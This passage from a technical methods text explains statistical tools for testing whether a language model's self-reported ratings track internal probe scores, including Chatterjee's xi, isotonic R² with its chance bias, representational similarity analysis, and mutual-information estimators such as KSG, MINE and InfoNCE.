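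To estimate a probe's reliability, a researcher can fit two probes on separate halves of the training questions and correlate their scores on the same conversations. For a rating, the researcher can ask the question in two ways and correlate the answers. The correlation of 0.126 between two formats of confidence rating, reported in the previous section, would be a worryingly low reliability. If the two formats are equally good measures of one state, neither can correlate with that state above √0.126 ≈ 0.35.

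Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation, but this correction is risky for language models. It assumes that the two measures have independent errors, but the network computes both the probe score and the rating from the same text. If cheerful wording raises both without changing the state of interest, the observed correlation may already be too high, and the correction would raise it further. Two probes can also agree because they make the same mistake, so high reliability shows only that a probe measures something consistently.

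### Polyserial correlation and Chatterjee's xi

Polyserial correlation avoids the ceiling by treating the written digit as a coarse version of a hidden continuous rating and estimating how strongly that rating correlates with the probe score. It assumes that the rating and the score are jointly normal and that the digit changes when the rating crosses a fixed threshold. If the output has only two values, a simple estimate is Pearson's r (called point-biserial in this case) multiplied by √(pq)/φ(z). Here p and q are the shares of the two digits, z is the point that divides a standard normal distribution in those proportions, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z.

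For the written digits in the ten-turn example, this gives 0.52 × 0.300/0.1755 = 0.89, which is much closer to the 0.96 for the expected ratings. But a maximum-likelihood fit to the same digits would give 1, because a single threshold separates the turn with the 8 from all the others. With so few distinct answers, the estimate depends mostly on the assumptions. Estimating a hidden rating is also less necessary for language models, because the probability of each digit is often available. Polyserial correlation is more useful for models that output only text, as long as their ratings are spread over several digits.

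Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, addresses a different limitation, the inability of the usual coefficients to detect relations that are not monotonic. To compute his coefficient, ξ (xi), sort the observations by probe score and let rᵢ be the rank of the i-th rating in that order. If the rating depends closely on the score, neighbouring ranks should be similar. Without ties,

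ξ = 1 − 3Σ|rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (n² − 1).

In large samples, ξ approaches 0 only if the variables are independent and 1 only if the rating is a function of the score. It would therefore detect the relation in the model that gives an 8 at both extremes. It needs no assumption about the shape of the relation or the distribution of the values, though the theory assumes independent observations.

In small samples, ξ can be well below 1 even for a perfect relation. Its maximum without ties is (n − 2)/(n + 1), or 0.73 for ten observations, and the expected ratings in the ten-turn example give 0.55. Chatterjee notes that ξ is sometimes less powerful than slower methods as a test of independence.

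A high ξ does not show the direction of the relation. *The exact region and an inequality between Chatterjee's and Spearman's rank correlations* (2025) proves that when ξ is 1, Spearman's ρ can take any value from −1 to 1. With Chatterjee's formula for ties, ξ for the written digits is 0.44, and it would still be 0.44 if the 8 came at turn 1, where the probe score is lowest. A researcher who wants to show that higher probe scores go with higher ratings needs one of the other coefficients.

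Unlike them, ξ is not symmetric. Chatterjee illustrates this with Francis Galton's 1875 data on the size of peas in mother and daughter plants. Predicting daughter from mother gives a ξ of about 0.11, while predicting mother from daughter gives 0.92, because of a quirk in how the data were collected or recorded. For self-reports, the 0.44 above measures how far the state determines the digit, but a user wants to know how far the digit determines the state. Computing ξ in that direction means sorting by the digit, which has many ties, so the result depends on how the researcher breaks them. Chatterjee recommends breaking them at random (*A Simple Bias Reduction for Chatterjee's Correlation*, 2023). Averaged over all possible orders of the tied values, ξ in this direction is only 0.04.

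### Representational similarity analysis

All the coefficients so far relate one number to another. Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis to compare systems that each produce many numbers, such as a brain region and a computer model. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe the steps in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. The researcher presents the same items to both systems and, for each system, calculates how dissimilar its responses to every pair of items are. This gives two square tables, each with a row and a column for every item. The researcher then correlates the entries above the diagonal of one table with those of the other. Because the method compares only the relations among the items, the researcher doesn't have to work out which neuron corresponds to which part of the model.

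The method also works on the ten-turn example, with the turns as items and the differences between them as dissimilarities. The Pearson correlation between the 45 differences in probe score and the 45 differences in rating is 0.88 for the expected ratings and 0.30 for the written digits. Reversing the rating scale would leave both correlations unchanged, because the distances between ratings would stay the same. A high correlation therefore can't show whether a model's ratings rise or fall as the probe score rises.

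The entries of a table are not independent. Ten turns give 45 pairs, but changing the rating of one turn alters nine of them, so a significance test that treats the pairs as separate observations will give p-values that are far too small. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, resample whole items instead of pairs to estimate the uncertainty.

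Nili and colleagues found that Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and tau-b are more likely than tau-a to score a simplified model that predicts many ties above the true one. They therefore recommend tau-a if any of the compared models predicts ties. The same reasoning applies to comparing written digits with expected ratings, because tau-a gives no credit for pairs with tied digits.

Noise in the measurements also limits how high the correlation can go. Some studies estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, and show it beside their results instead of correcting the correlations for noise. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* estimated the ceiling by correlating each participant's table with the average of the other participants' tables.

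*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, ICML 2026) used the method to test whether a language model's behaviour reveals how it represents word meanings. The researchers tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 English nouns. In a forced-choice task, the model saw a cue word and 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to the cue. Each of the other nouns appeared once as a candidate over 313 trials per cue. In a free-association task, the model saw only the cue and produced five words, and the researchers repeated this 126 times.

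For each task, the researchers counted how often each response followed each cue, giving less weight to responses that were common across cues. Two cues counted as similar if their patterns of responses were similar. The researchers then computed the Pearson correlation between these similarities and the similarities between the words' residual-stream vectors, over 500,000 pairs of words. Averaged over models, layers and ways of extracting the vectors, the correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association.

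Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to sparseness. In free association the responses can be any words, so two related cues may have few responses in common, in which case the similarity between them is mostly noise. Forced choice puts all the responses into the same 5,000 columns. It also has the model judge relatedness directly, which may partly explain its higher correlation. The amount of data does not explain the gap, since both tasks yielded more than 600 usable responses per cue. The internal vectors were also the same in both comparisons, so the low correlation for free association reflects the task more than the models. A weak correlation between a self-report and a probe could likewise come from the form of the question.

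The 0.43 has to be compared with a baseline before it can be used as evidence about a particular model. FastText, an older set of word vectors with no connection to these models, reached 0.20, slightly more than free association. The average similarities inside the other seven models reached 0.74, so a model's internal geometry was much easier to predict from other models' activations than from its own behaviour. When predicting similarities between held-out words, FastText, another language model called BERT and the seven other models together explained 57% of the variance. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points on average, and adding free association raised it by 0.2. The gain from forced choice suggests that behaviour carries some information specific to the model, but most of what the 0.43 reflects is common to all the models.

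## Monotone regression

Spearman's correlation measures how well the order of the ratings matches the order of the probe scores. Monotone regression, also called isotonic regression, predicts the ratings themselves by fitting the never-decreasing curve that comes closest to them. Isotonic R² is the share of the ratings' variance that this curve explains. In the March version of their study, Martorell and Bianchi call it "introspective fidelity" and report it alongside Spearman's ρ, because ratings may follow the order of the probe scores on average but scatter widely at any given score.

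Isotonic R² doesn't assume a straight line, and ties in the ratings don't lower its maximum. But it is almost always above zero even when the ratings are unrelated to the probe, and by a large amount in small samples.

### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

Sort the observations by probe score and call the ratings R₁, …, Rₙ. The fitted values f₁, …, fₙ minimise

Σ(Rᵢ − fᵢ)², subject to f₁ ≤ f₂ ≤ … ≤ fₙ.

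The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds them exactly:

1. Treat each rating as a block of its own.
2. Go through the blocks from left to right. If a block's mean is lower than the mean of the block before it, merge the two and take the mean of all their ratings.
3. Compare the merged block with the one before it, and merge again if necessary.
4. Stop when the block means never decrease.

In the ten-turn example, the expected ratings start with 6.6 and 6.8, which are in order. The third, 6.7, is lower than 6.8, so the algorithm pools turns 2 and 3 at their mean, 6.75. This is still above 6.6, so turn 1 stays separate. (If the third rating had been 6.2, the pooled mean would have been 6.5, and turn 1 would have joined the block.) The algorithm pools turns 5 and 6, and turns 8 and 9, in the same way.

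| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected rating | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Isotonic fit | 6.6 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 6.9 | 7.05 | 7.05 | 7.2 | 7.35 | 7.35 | 7.6 |

Each pooled pair misses its two ratings by 0.05, so the squared residuals add up to 0.015. The squared deviations of the ratings from their mean add up to 0.924. Therefore

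R² = 1 − SS_res/SS_tot = 1 − 0.015/0.924 = 0.98.

A straight line would explain 0.93 of the variance. No non-decreasing transformation of the predictor can achieve a higher R² than the isotonic fit (*Refactor Analysis*, 2026). The isotonic fit can pass through every point if the ratings rise at every step (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, 2026).

The written digits, nine 7s followed by an 8, are already in non-decreasing order, so the algorithm pools nothing and R² is 1, even though the digits' Spearman correlation with the probe is only 0.52. The perfect score depends entirely on the position of the 8. R² would be 0.44 if the 8 came at turn 9, 0.26 at turn 8, and zero at turn 1. Chance alone would produce a perfect score one time in ten, as with gamma.

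### Direction, scale and choice of predictor

Isotonic regression requires the researcher to decide in advance that the curve should rise. If the ratings in the ten-turn example ran in the opposite order, the algorithm would pool all ten turns into one block. R² would be zero, as it would be for ratings with no trend, although Spearman's ρ would be −0.96.

This happened in the March version with Llama-3.1-8B. Its focus ratings had a Spearman correlation of −0.23 with the focus probe, clearly different from zero, and an isotonic R² of 0.007. Its impulsivity ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the impulsivity probe, which was not significant, and an R² of 0.003. Both R² values are near zero, so they don't distinguish the reversed relation from the undetectable one.

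Martorell and Bianchi fixed the sign of each probe before the analysis. They had trained the wellbeing and impulsivity probes with the poles reversed and then flipped the scores, to check that the results didn't depend on the labelling. A researcher who tried both directions and kept the higher R² would get a high R² by chance more often. With one 8 among ten digits, the probability of a perfect R² would double to one in five.

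R² also depends on which variable the curve predicts. In the ten-turn example, predicting the written digit from the probe score gives an R² of 1. Predicting the probe score from the digit gives 0.27, because the nine turns with a 7 have scores from 1 to 9, and the best single prediction for them is 5. As with Chatterjee's ξ, the second figure is the one that matters to a user. For the expected ratings, R² is 0.98 in both directions.

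Isotonic R² uses only the order of the probe scores, but unlike a rank correlation, it depends on the distances between ratings. A few distant ratings can therefore dominate it. Suppose the fifth of the answers with the lowest probe scores have ratings near 2, the rest have ratings near 8, and the order of the ratings within each group is random. Spearman's ρ is then about 0.48, while R² can be close to 1. A similar pattern could explain why Qwen 2.5 7B had a ρ of 0.49 but an R² of 0.76 for wellbeing in the March version.

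A low R², like a low rank correlation, does not prove independence. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), a study of methods for explaining hidden representations, concludes that two of its metrics are independent from a rank correlation near zero and a set of isotonic curves. But the correlation had a small p-value, which is evidence against independence even if the relation is weak.

### The value expected by chance

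Isotonic regression follows random rises in the data and averages away the falls, so it explains some variance even in pure noise. The average amount it explains can be calculated exactly if the ratings are independent and normally distributed with a constant mean.

R² doesn't depend on the mean or the scale of the ratings, so take the mean to be zero and the variance to be one. The fit is then the non-decreasing sequence nearest to n random numbers. *Multivariate extensions of isotonic regression and total variation denoising* (2019) gives the general definition of a set's statistical dimension, which for sets like this one is the expected squared length of that nearest sequence. For non-decreasing sequences it equals

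Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

a result that *Compressed sensing and optimal denoising of monotone signals* (2017) takes from earlier work by Amelunxen and colleagues.

The fit has the same mean as the data, and this mean accounts for 1 of the expected squared length. The expected variation of the fit around the mean is therefore Hₙ − 1, while the expected variation of the data is n − 1. For normal noise, R² is independent of the total variation, so the mean of the ratio equals the ratio of the means:

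E[R²] = (Hₙ − 1)/(n − 1).

| Observations | Expected number of distinct fitted values (Hₙ) | Expected R² with no relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 4.3 | 0.084 |
| 400 | 6.6 | 0.014 |

The middle column comes from a result in *On the Degrees of Freedom in Shape-Restricted Regression* (Meyer and Woodroofe, 2000), which measures the effective dimension of a monotone fit by its number of distinct values. Without a trend, the expected number is also Hₙ. An ordinary regression with k useless predictors has an expected R² of k/(n − 1), so fitting a monotone curve to 40 observations with no trend raises the expected R² as much as adding 3.3 useless predictors.

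The average R² is the same for collapsed outputs. Rossellini and colleagues prove that when an output has only two values, the fit can have at most about 0.88·n^(2/3) distinct values, or roughly 48 for 400 observations. This limit doesn't reduce the bias. Averaging R² over the ten possible positions of the 8 among the written digits gives 0.21, the same as for normal noise. Shuffling any fixed set of ratings gives this average, provided that the ratings are not all equal and the probe scores have no ties.

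Statisticians worked out the full distribution of the isotonic R² long before anyone applied it to language models. Textbooks by Barlow and colleagues and by Robertson, Wright and Dykstra (1988) cover this distribution. Their test compares a constant mean with a non-decreasing one. If Λ is the ratio of the two maximised likelihoods and all observations have the same unknown variance, then 1 − Λ^(2/n) equals the isotonic R². *Isotonic regression for metallic microstructure data* (Vittorietti, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of test to examine whether the distortion of a metal's crystal structure increases with the number of carbide particles.

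If the outputs are unrelated to the internal states and the errors are normal, R² follows a mixture of beta distributions. Singh and Wright state the general result in *The Level Probabilities for a Simple Loop Ordering*. When the fit has L distinct values, R² has a beta distribution with parameters (L − 1)/2 and (n − L)/2, and the probability of each L gives its weight in the mixture. With 40 independent observations, R² exceeds 0.23 by chance about one time in twenty. With ten, the corresponding threshold is about 0.64.

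An ordinary F-test treats the number of steps as fixed in advance, although the data determine it. *MSstatsResponse*, a method for finding proteins that respond to a drug, uses this test and describes its p-values as only approximate. *A non-parametric framework for estimating threshold limit values* uses the steps to look for the exposure at which a health risk begins to rise. But pure noise produces about three steps in ten observations, so a jump in the curve is weak evidence that a model's ratings respond only above some threshold.

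The bias remains when there is a real relation. Meyer and Woodroofe simulated 50 observations from a rising straight line with a noise standard deviation of 0.25, and the isotonic fit underestimated the noise variance by 30% on average. With evenly spaced predictors between 0 and 1, that underestimate would raise R² from a true value of 0.57 to roughly 0.70.

### Random directions and single turns

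The four random directions that Martorell and Bianchi used as controls in the March version all had a positive isotonic R².

| Concept | Trained probe, R² | Random direction, R² | Random direction, Spearman's ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wellbeing | 0.48 | 0.037 | −0.11 |
| Interest | 0.54 | 0.103 | 0.10 |
| Focus | 0.12 | 0.031 | 0.17 |
| Impulsivity | 0.31 | 0.114 | −0.03 |

For impulsivity, the random direction explained 11% of the variance, although the ranks showed almost no trend. All four R² values are well above the 0.014 expected from 400 independent observations, probably mainly because the observations come from only 40 conversations, and turns within a conversation resemble one another. The four values average 0.07, close to the 0.084 expected from 40 independent observations. A random direction can also contain some real information about a conversation, so its R² may not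 be due to chance alone.

The trained probes did better than their controls for all four concepts, and for wellbeing, interest and impulsivity the gap is too large for this bias to explain. The result for focus is less certain, because its R² of 0.12 is four times that of its own control but barely higher than those of the controls for interest and impulsivity. Martorell and Bianchi tested the differences by resampling conversations, and all four were significant. However, they drew only one random direction per layer for each concept, so the test could not account for how much the control varies between draws. Drawing several hundred random directions would show where 0.12 falls in the range of R² values they produce.

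The bias is larger in Martorell and Bianchi's turn-by-turn analysis, which has only 40 observations per estimate. Between the first turn and the tenth, R² rose by 0.31 for wellbeing, 0.27 for interest and 0.17 for focus, and fell by 0.28 for impulsivity. The bias largely cancels in these differences, but the random variation does not. R² at a single turn can easily reach 0.17 with no coupling, so the rise for focus is weak evidence of stronger coupling by itself. They support the changes with a separate regression in which the slope of the rating on the probe score can vary with the turn. This is better evidence that the relation changed, although a steeper slope does not necessarily mean a higher R².

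### Held-out R², permutation and a signed statistic

The most direct remedy is to fit the curve on some conversations and compute R² on others. Noise fitted in the first set won't recur in the second, so a useless curve will have an R² around zero or below.

The ten-turn example is a single conversation, but leaving out one turn at a time illustrates the effect. If we predict each omitted turn by interpolating between the fitted values on either side, or from the nearest fitted value at the ends, R² falls from 0.98 to 0.74 for the expected ratings and from 1 to −0.39 for the written digits. No curve fitted to turns 1 to 9 could have predicted the 8. A real study should leave out whole conversations, because otherwise neighbouring turns that are nearly identical to the omitted one can help the curve predict it.

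Researchers can also keep the in-sample R² and estimate its chance level by permutation. *On the Adaptive Partition Approach to the Detection of Multiple Change-Points* does this for a related statistic whose distribution is too hard to derive, repeatedly shuffling the observations and refitting the model. Shuffling single turns would be wrong for conversations because it would destroy the dependence between turns and produce a chance level near 0.014. Researchers should instead pair each conversation's ten probe scores with the ten ratings from another conversation, keeping the turns in order. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an R² at least as high as the observed one, and the average R² over the shuffles estimates the chance level.

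A bootstrap confidence interval can't replace this test. Martorell and Bianchi rightly resample whole conversations for their intervals, but each resample requires fitting a new curve, which again follows the noise. In-sample R² is never negative, so an interval above zero is not evidence of a relation.

A smoother curve also reduces the problem. *Inference using shape-restricted regression splines* (Meyer, 2008) compares isotonic regression with monotone splines, which are smooth curves built from a few polynomial pieces. With 40 observations from a rising straight line, the root mean squared error was 0.43 for isotonic regression and 0.31 for a spline with two interior joints. On an S-shaped curve with a steep middle, the same spline was only slightly better than isotonic regression (0.47 against 0.52), but a spline with four joints reduced the error to 0.35. The researcher has to choose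 the number of joints, preferably before seeing the results.

None of these methods reveals a reversed relation, because they all fit a rising curve. Isotonic R² therefore needs a signed statistic beside it, such as Spearman's ρ or the slope of the rating on the probe score. If R² is near zero and ρ is clearly negative, the ratings tend to fall as the probe score rises. The probe may have the wrong sign, or the model may be reporting the opposite of its state.

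## Mutual information and its estimators

Most of the statistics in the last two sections detect only a tendency for ratings to rise or fall with the probe score. Mutual information measures the strength of any form of dependence, in bits. But it is hard to estimate from a few hundred observations, and for some pairs of variables it has a fixed value that can't be used to learn how the network works.

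### Entropy and what reduces it

The entropy H(R), used earlier as a check for collapse, measures how uncertain the rating is before anyone looks inside the model. The conditional entropy H(R | S) is the average uncertainty that remains once the probe score is known. Mutual information is the difference:

I(S; R) = H(R) − H(R | S) = Σ p(s, r) log [p(s, r) / (p(s) p(r))].

The sum runs over all pairs of values and compares how often each pair occurs with how often it would occur if S and R were independent. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

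Mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent. The polite model from the section on correlations answers 8 at both extremes of its wellbeing score and 6 in between. If the score is extreme in half of the cases, H(R) is 1 bit. Knowing the score removes all of that uncertainty, so I(S; R) is also 1 bit, even though Pearson's r and the rank coefficients are zero.

The unit also has a practical meaning, which Bowsher and Voliotis (2014) derive from decision theory in *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error*. A forecaster assigns a probability to every possible rating and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the rating that occurs. Mutual information is the forecaster's average gain from seeing the probe score first.

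Unlike isotonic R² and Chatterjee's ξ, mutual information is symmetric, but the share of one variable's uncertainty that the other removes depends on the direction. Suppose a score with an entropy of 3.32 bits determines a digit with an entropy of 0.47 bits. The score removes all the uncertainty about the digit, but the digit removes only 14% of the uncertainty about the score.

### Why the whole set of activations is the wrong variable

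Since mutual information works for vectors as well as single numbers, a researcher might try to avoid probes altogether and measure the information between the rating and all the activations, h. Under greedy decoding, this always gives the same answer. The activations determine the digit, so H(R | h) is zero and

I(R; h) = H(R).

Suppose one model computes its rating from a representation of its wellbeing, and another computes it from the number of exclamation marks in the user's last message. If the two models give each digit with the same frequency, they have the same I(R; h). A researcher could compute this value by counting the digits, without measuring h.

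Sampling the digit doesn't help, because H(R | h) is then the average entropy of the model's digit probabilities, which is also a property of the output. If each answer in the ten-turn example splits its probability between two neighbouring digits, the sampled digits have an entropy of 1.08 bits overall and 0.71 bits on average within a turn. The difference, 0.37 bits, is the mutual information between the digit and all the activations, and it would be the same for any mechanism that produced these probabilities.

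If a continuous output is an exact function of a continuous input, the mutual information is usually infinite, because the output's decimal places could in principle encode unlimited detail about the input. Mesner and Shalizi (2019) note in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* that the ratio of probabilities inside the logarithm is then not well defined.

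Researchers studying image classifiers ran into this problem during a long dispute over the information bottleneck, the theory that a good network keeps what it needs to predict the label and discards the rest of the input. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the mutual information between a layer and the input first rose during training and then fell for a long time. They linked this fall, which they called compression, to the network's ability to handle new data.

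The networks were deterministic, so the true information could not have fallen. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) points out that with a finite set of distinct inputs, this information is constant for almost any setting of the weights, because the network gives each input its own activations. The fall was in an estimate computed after sorting each neuron's output into bins. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with several bin sizes for the original network, which had 4,096 possible inputs. The curves changed shape with the bin size, and with small bins they settled at ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats, the entropy of the inputs.

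*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) gives an example of how much bin width can change the estimate. There are 512 inputs from four equally common classes, and the activations form one cluster per class. The estimate is close to 0 bits if the bins are so wide that nearly everything falls into one of them, 2 bits if each cluster has its own bin, and 9 bits, the true value, if the bins are so narrow that each input has its own.

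The binned estimates still showed that inputs of the same class were moving closer together. Goldfeld and colleagues confirmed this by adding a little random noise to every hidden neuron. The noise makes the mutual information finite, and roughly equal to the logarithm of the number of clusters that can still be distinguished. But the claimed link between compression and generalisation has not held up well. Of the 20 studies in Geiger's review, five found no compression and nine found inconsistent results. Geiger judges the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one.

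Studies of language models still rely on coarse versions of the activations. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trains a small network to replace each block's hidden state with one code from a short list, then counts how often each pair of codes occurs together. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) quantises the vectors of individual tokens and measures their mutual information with the token and up to three tokens of context. Discarding detail is reasonable if it is irrelevant, but the resulting estimate applies to the codes and could change with a different codebook.

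A claim about self-reports therefore needs to specify an S with few dimensions, such as the one-dimensional probe score that Martorell and Bianchi use. Processing a variable cannot add information, so I(S; R) is at most I(h; R). It can be much lower, because a single score leaves out most of the activations. I(S; R) can therefore distinguish the model that rates its mood by its wellbeing from the one that counts exclamation marks.

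### Counting pairs in bins

The simplest estimator, the plug-in estimator, sorts the scores and ratings into bins and treats the observed proportions as the true probabilities.

Without binning, the estimate fails on the ten-turn example for the same reason as above. Every probe score occurs only once, so the score appears to determine the digit, and the estimate equals the full entropy of the digits, 0.47 bits, wherever the single 8 falls. The expected ratings are all different, so they give 3.32 bits in any order, including a random one.

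Dividing the turns into a first and a second half helps only a little. The mutual information is then 0.11 bits for the written digits, again wherever the 8 appears. It is 0.28 bits for the expected ratings, also divided into a lower and an upper half, but about one in five random shuffles of the ratings would give at least that much.

Random data give positive estimates because chance makes some combinations more common than others, and the formula counts every such difference as dependence. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error from a classical result. With N independent observations, the estimated entropy of a variable with k categories is too low by about (k − 1)/2N nats. Mutual information equals H(S) + H(R) − H(S, R). If S has a categories and R has b, the pair has ab categories, and the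 three errors add up to

bias ≈ [−(a − 1) − (b − 1) + (ab − 1)] / 2N = (a − 1)(b − 1) / 2N nats.

For ten score bins, ten digits and 400 observations, the bias is 81/800 = 0.101 nats, or 0.146 bits. The mutual information between two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.2 is only 0.029 bits, a fifth of that bias.

The same formula gives a significance test. If the variables are independent, 2N times the estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (a − 1)(b − 1) degrees of freedom. In this case, the estimate exceeds 0.19 bits about one time in twenty. A true correlation of 0.2 would produce an estimate of around 0.17 bits, so the test would usually miss it. The test allows for every possible pattern, which makes it much less sensitive to any particular one. Pearson's r would usually detect the correlation, because 0.2 is four standard errors from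 zero in a sample of 400.

Coarser bins reduce the bias but also lose real information. With both variables split at the median, the bias for 400 observations falls to 0.002 bits. The information between two normal variables with a correlation of 0.2 also falls, from 0.029 to 0.012 bits, but is now several times larger than the bias.

Uncorrected estimates also favour variables with more categories, because the bias grows with the number of categories. With ten score bins and 400 observations, the bias is 0.44 bits for a model that uses 28 different confidence ratings, as one of Dai and Wang's models did, and 0.03 bits for a model that uses three. The first model could appear to track its internal state far better only because it used more ratings.

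The obvious remedy is to subtract the expected bias, as Bâ and *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) do. The corrected estimate can be slightly negative, which means the data show no more dependence than expected by chance. But the formula assumes that every cell of the table contains a reasonable number of observations, and it requires the number of possible categories, which may be higher than the number observed.

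*A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, written for recordings of brain activity, includes a simulation in which the plug-in estimate became accurate at about 100 trials per stimulus for each possible response, while two of the more refined corrections needed only about three. If the score bins are the stimuli and the digits are the responses, a ten-by-ten table would need about 10,000 observations without correction and 300 with either of these corrections. These figures come from simulated neurons, so they are only a rough guide for language models.

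Another common correction is to subtract the average of the estimates obtained from shuffled data. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* used 100 random orders of the stimuli and found the corrected estimate slightly too low when the true information was high. The toolbox study found a large underestimate. It attributed this to shuffling spreading the responses to each stimulus over more values, which makes their distribution harder to estimate and exaggerates the bias. The problem should be smaller for self-reports, where the true information is often low. Shuffling is still a good test for any dependence, provided it keeps each conversation together, as with isotonic R².

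### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid fixed bins by adapting to how densely the data lie. The most widely used is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, who introduced it in 2004. Mesner and Shalizi explain how it works:

1. Plot each observation as a point, with its score on one axis and its rating on the other.
2. For each point i, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their differences in score and in rating.
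3. Count how many other points have a score within that distance, whatever their rating, and call this number n_S. Count those with a rating within it, and call this number n_R.
4. Average over all points:

I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − mean of [ψ(n_S + 1) + ψ(n_R + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats.

If score and rating are independent, many points will be close to point i in score but far from it in rating, and vice versa, so the two counts are large and the estimate is low. If the two are closely related, points with similar scores also have similar ratings, so the counts stay small.

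Mutual information does not depend on the units of either variable, but a KSG estimate from a small sample does. For the expected ratings in the ten-turn example, with k = 1, the estimate is only 0.03 bits. The scores are at least one unit apart while all the ratings lie within one unit, so every point's neighbourhood includes nearly all the ratings. Replacing both variables by their ranks raises the estimate to 2.6 bits. Ten points are too few to trust either figure, but the difference shows why researchers should put both variables on a common scale before estimating.

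KSG also assumes that both variables are continuous, so that no two observations coincide. Written digits violate this assumption, and so may expected ratings that bunch around whole numbers. *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a variable has both repeated and continuous values, KSG remains biased even with unlimited data.

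Their repair changes k only when the distance to a point's k-th neighbour is zero, which means the point is one of several identical observations. The estimator then replaces k with the number of those observations. The counts now also include points exactly on the boundary. The result is the plug-in estimate for purely discrete data and the KSG estimate for purely continuous data.

Mesner and Shalizi found that Gao and colleagues' method still underestimates mutual information when several points lie at exactly the same nonzero distance, which happens easily when ratings are whole numbers. The method counts all of these points in n_S and n_R but keeps the original k. Mesner and Shalizi instead set k to the number of points at or within that distance. Their estimator also extends to mutual information conditional on a third variable, such as a summary of the input.

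All of these methods work far better on data with few dimensions. Mesner and Shalizi report that the bias of KSG shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the total number of dimensions. For one score and one rating, d is 2, so four times as much data halves the bias. For a rating and a residual-stream vector with 3,000 entries, four times as much data would reduce the bias by less than 0.05%.

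### Neural estimators and their limits

Neural estimators, which are meant for high-dimensional data, train a network called a critic to tell real pairs of observations from mismatched ones. The better the critic can do this, the more information the two variables share.

MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for the critic T that maximises

E_real[T(s, r)] − log E_mismatched[exp T(s, r)].

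The first term is the critic's average output on real pairs. The second is the logarithm of the average exponential of its output on pairs whose members come from different observations. The first term minus the second is at most the true mutual information for any critic, and equals it for the best possible critic.

This guarantee holds for exact averages, but a study can only estimate them from samples. The average of an exponential can depend almost entirely on rare pairs with a very high output. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, show that a sample of N pairs has at least a one-in-four chance of missing an event with probability 1/N. A reliable lower bound must allow for such missed events, so the MINE bound cannot guarantee more than ln N nats. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs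 only a moderate number of samples.

Their main theorem applies to any procedure whose output, for every distribution, is below the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. With N ≥ 50 samples, that output will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96%. To show in this way that the mutual information is at least 100 bits, a researcher would need about 90 trillion samples.

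InfoNCE, another popular estimator, has a lower ceiling that is easier to see. The critic receives one score and K ratings, one of which belongs to the score, and tries to identify it. The estimate is the average of

log [exp T(sᵢ, rᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ exp T(sᵢ, rⱼ))].

The sum in the denominator includes the term in the numerator, so the fraction cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed log K. With K = 128 candidates, the estimate is at most 7 bits, however strong the dependence.

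Neither limit matters much for a rating from 0 to 9, since a rating with ten possible values can carry at most 3.32 bits, and the theorem allows guarantees of up to 24.5 bits for 400 observations. The limits matter when both variables are large vectors, as when a study compares two layers of a network.

McAllester and Stratos propose estimating the two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. For self-reports, the researcher fits one model that predicts the digit from digit frequencies alone and another that also uses the probe score, then compares their average log loss on new conversations. The reduction in loss estimates the mutual information. An overfitted predictor will have a higher loss on new data, so fitting noise doesn't inflate this estimate as it does the plug-in estimate. The estimate has no formal guarantee, but a poor predictor of the digit from the score will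 tend to make it too low.

### Tests against known answers

Researchers test estimators on artificial data with known mutual information. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) did this in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. They generated two sets of ten related numbers that shared exactly 4 bits, then passed each set through a fixed random network to produce 500-entry vectors. InfoNCE and SMILE, a version of MINE that limits the critic's output, both gave estimates close to 4 bits with only about 256 samples.

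The estimates were accurate because the vectors had only ten underlying dimensions. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 or 500 dimensions, the InfoNCE estimates were far too low even with about 100,000 samples. When the true value was raised to 8 bits, InfoNCE stopped near its ceiling of 7 bits, while SMILE overestimated the information more as the sample grew. A variant of SMILE that adds noise to the critic's internal representation remained accurate.

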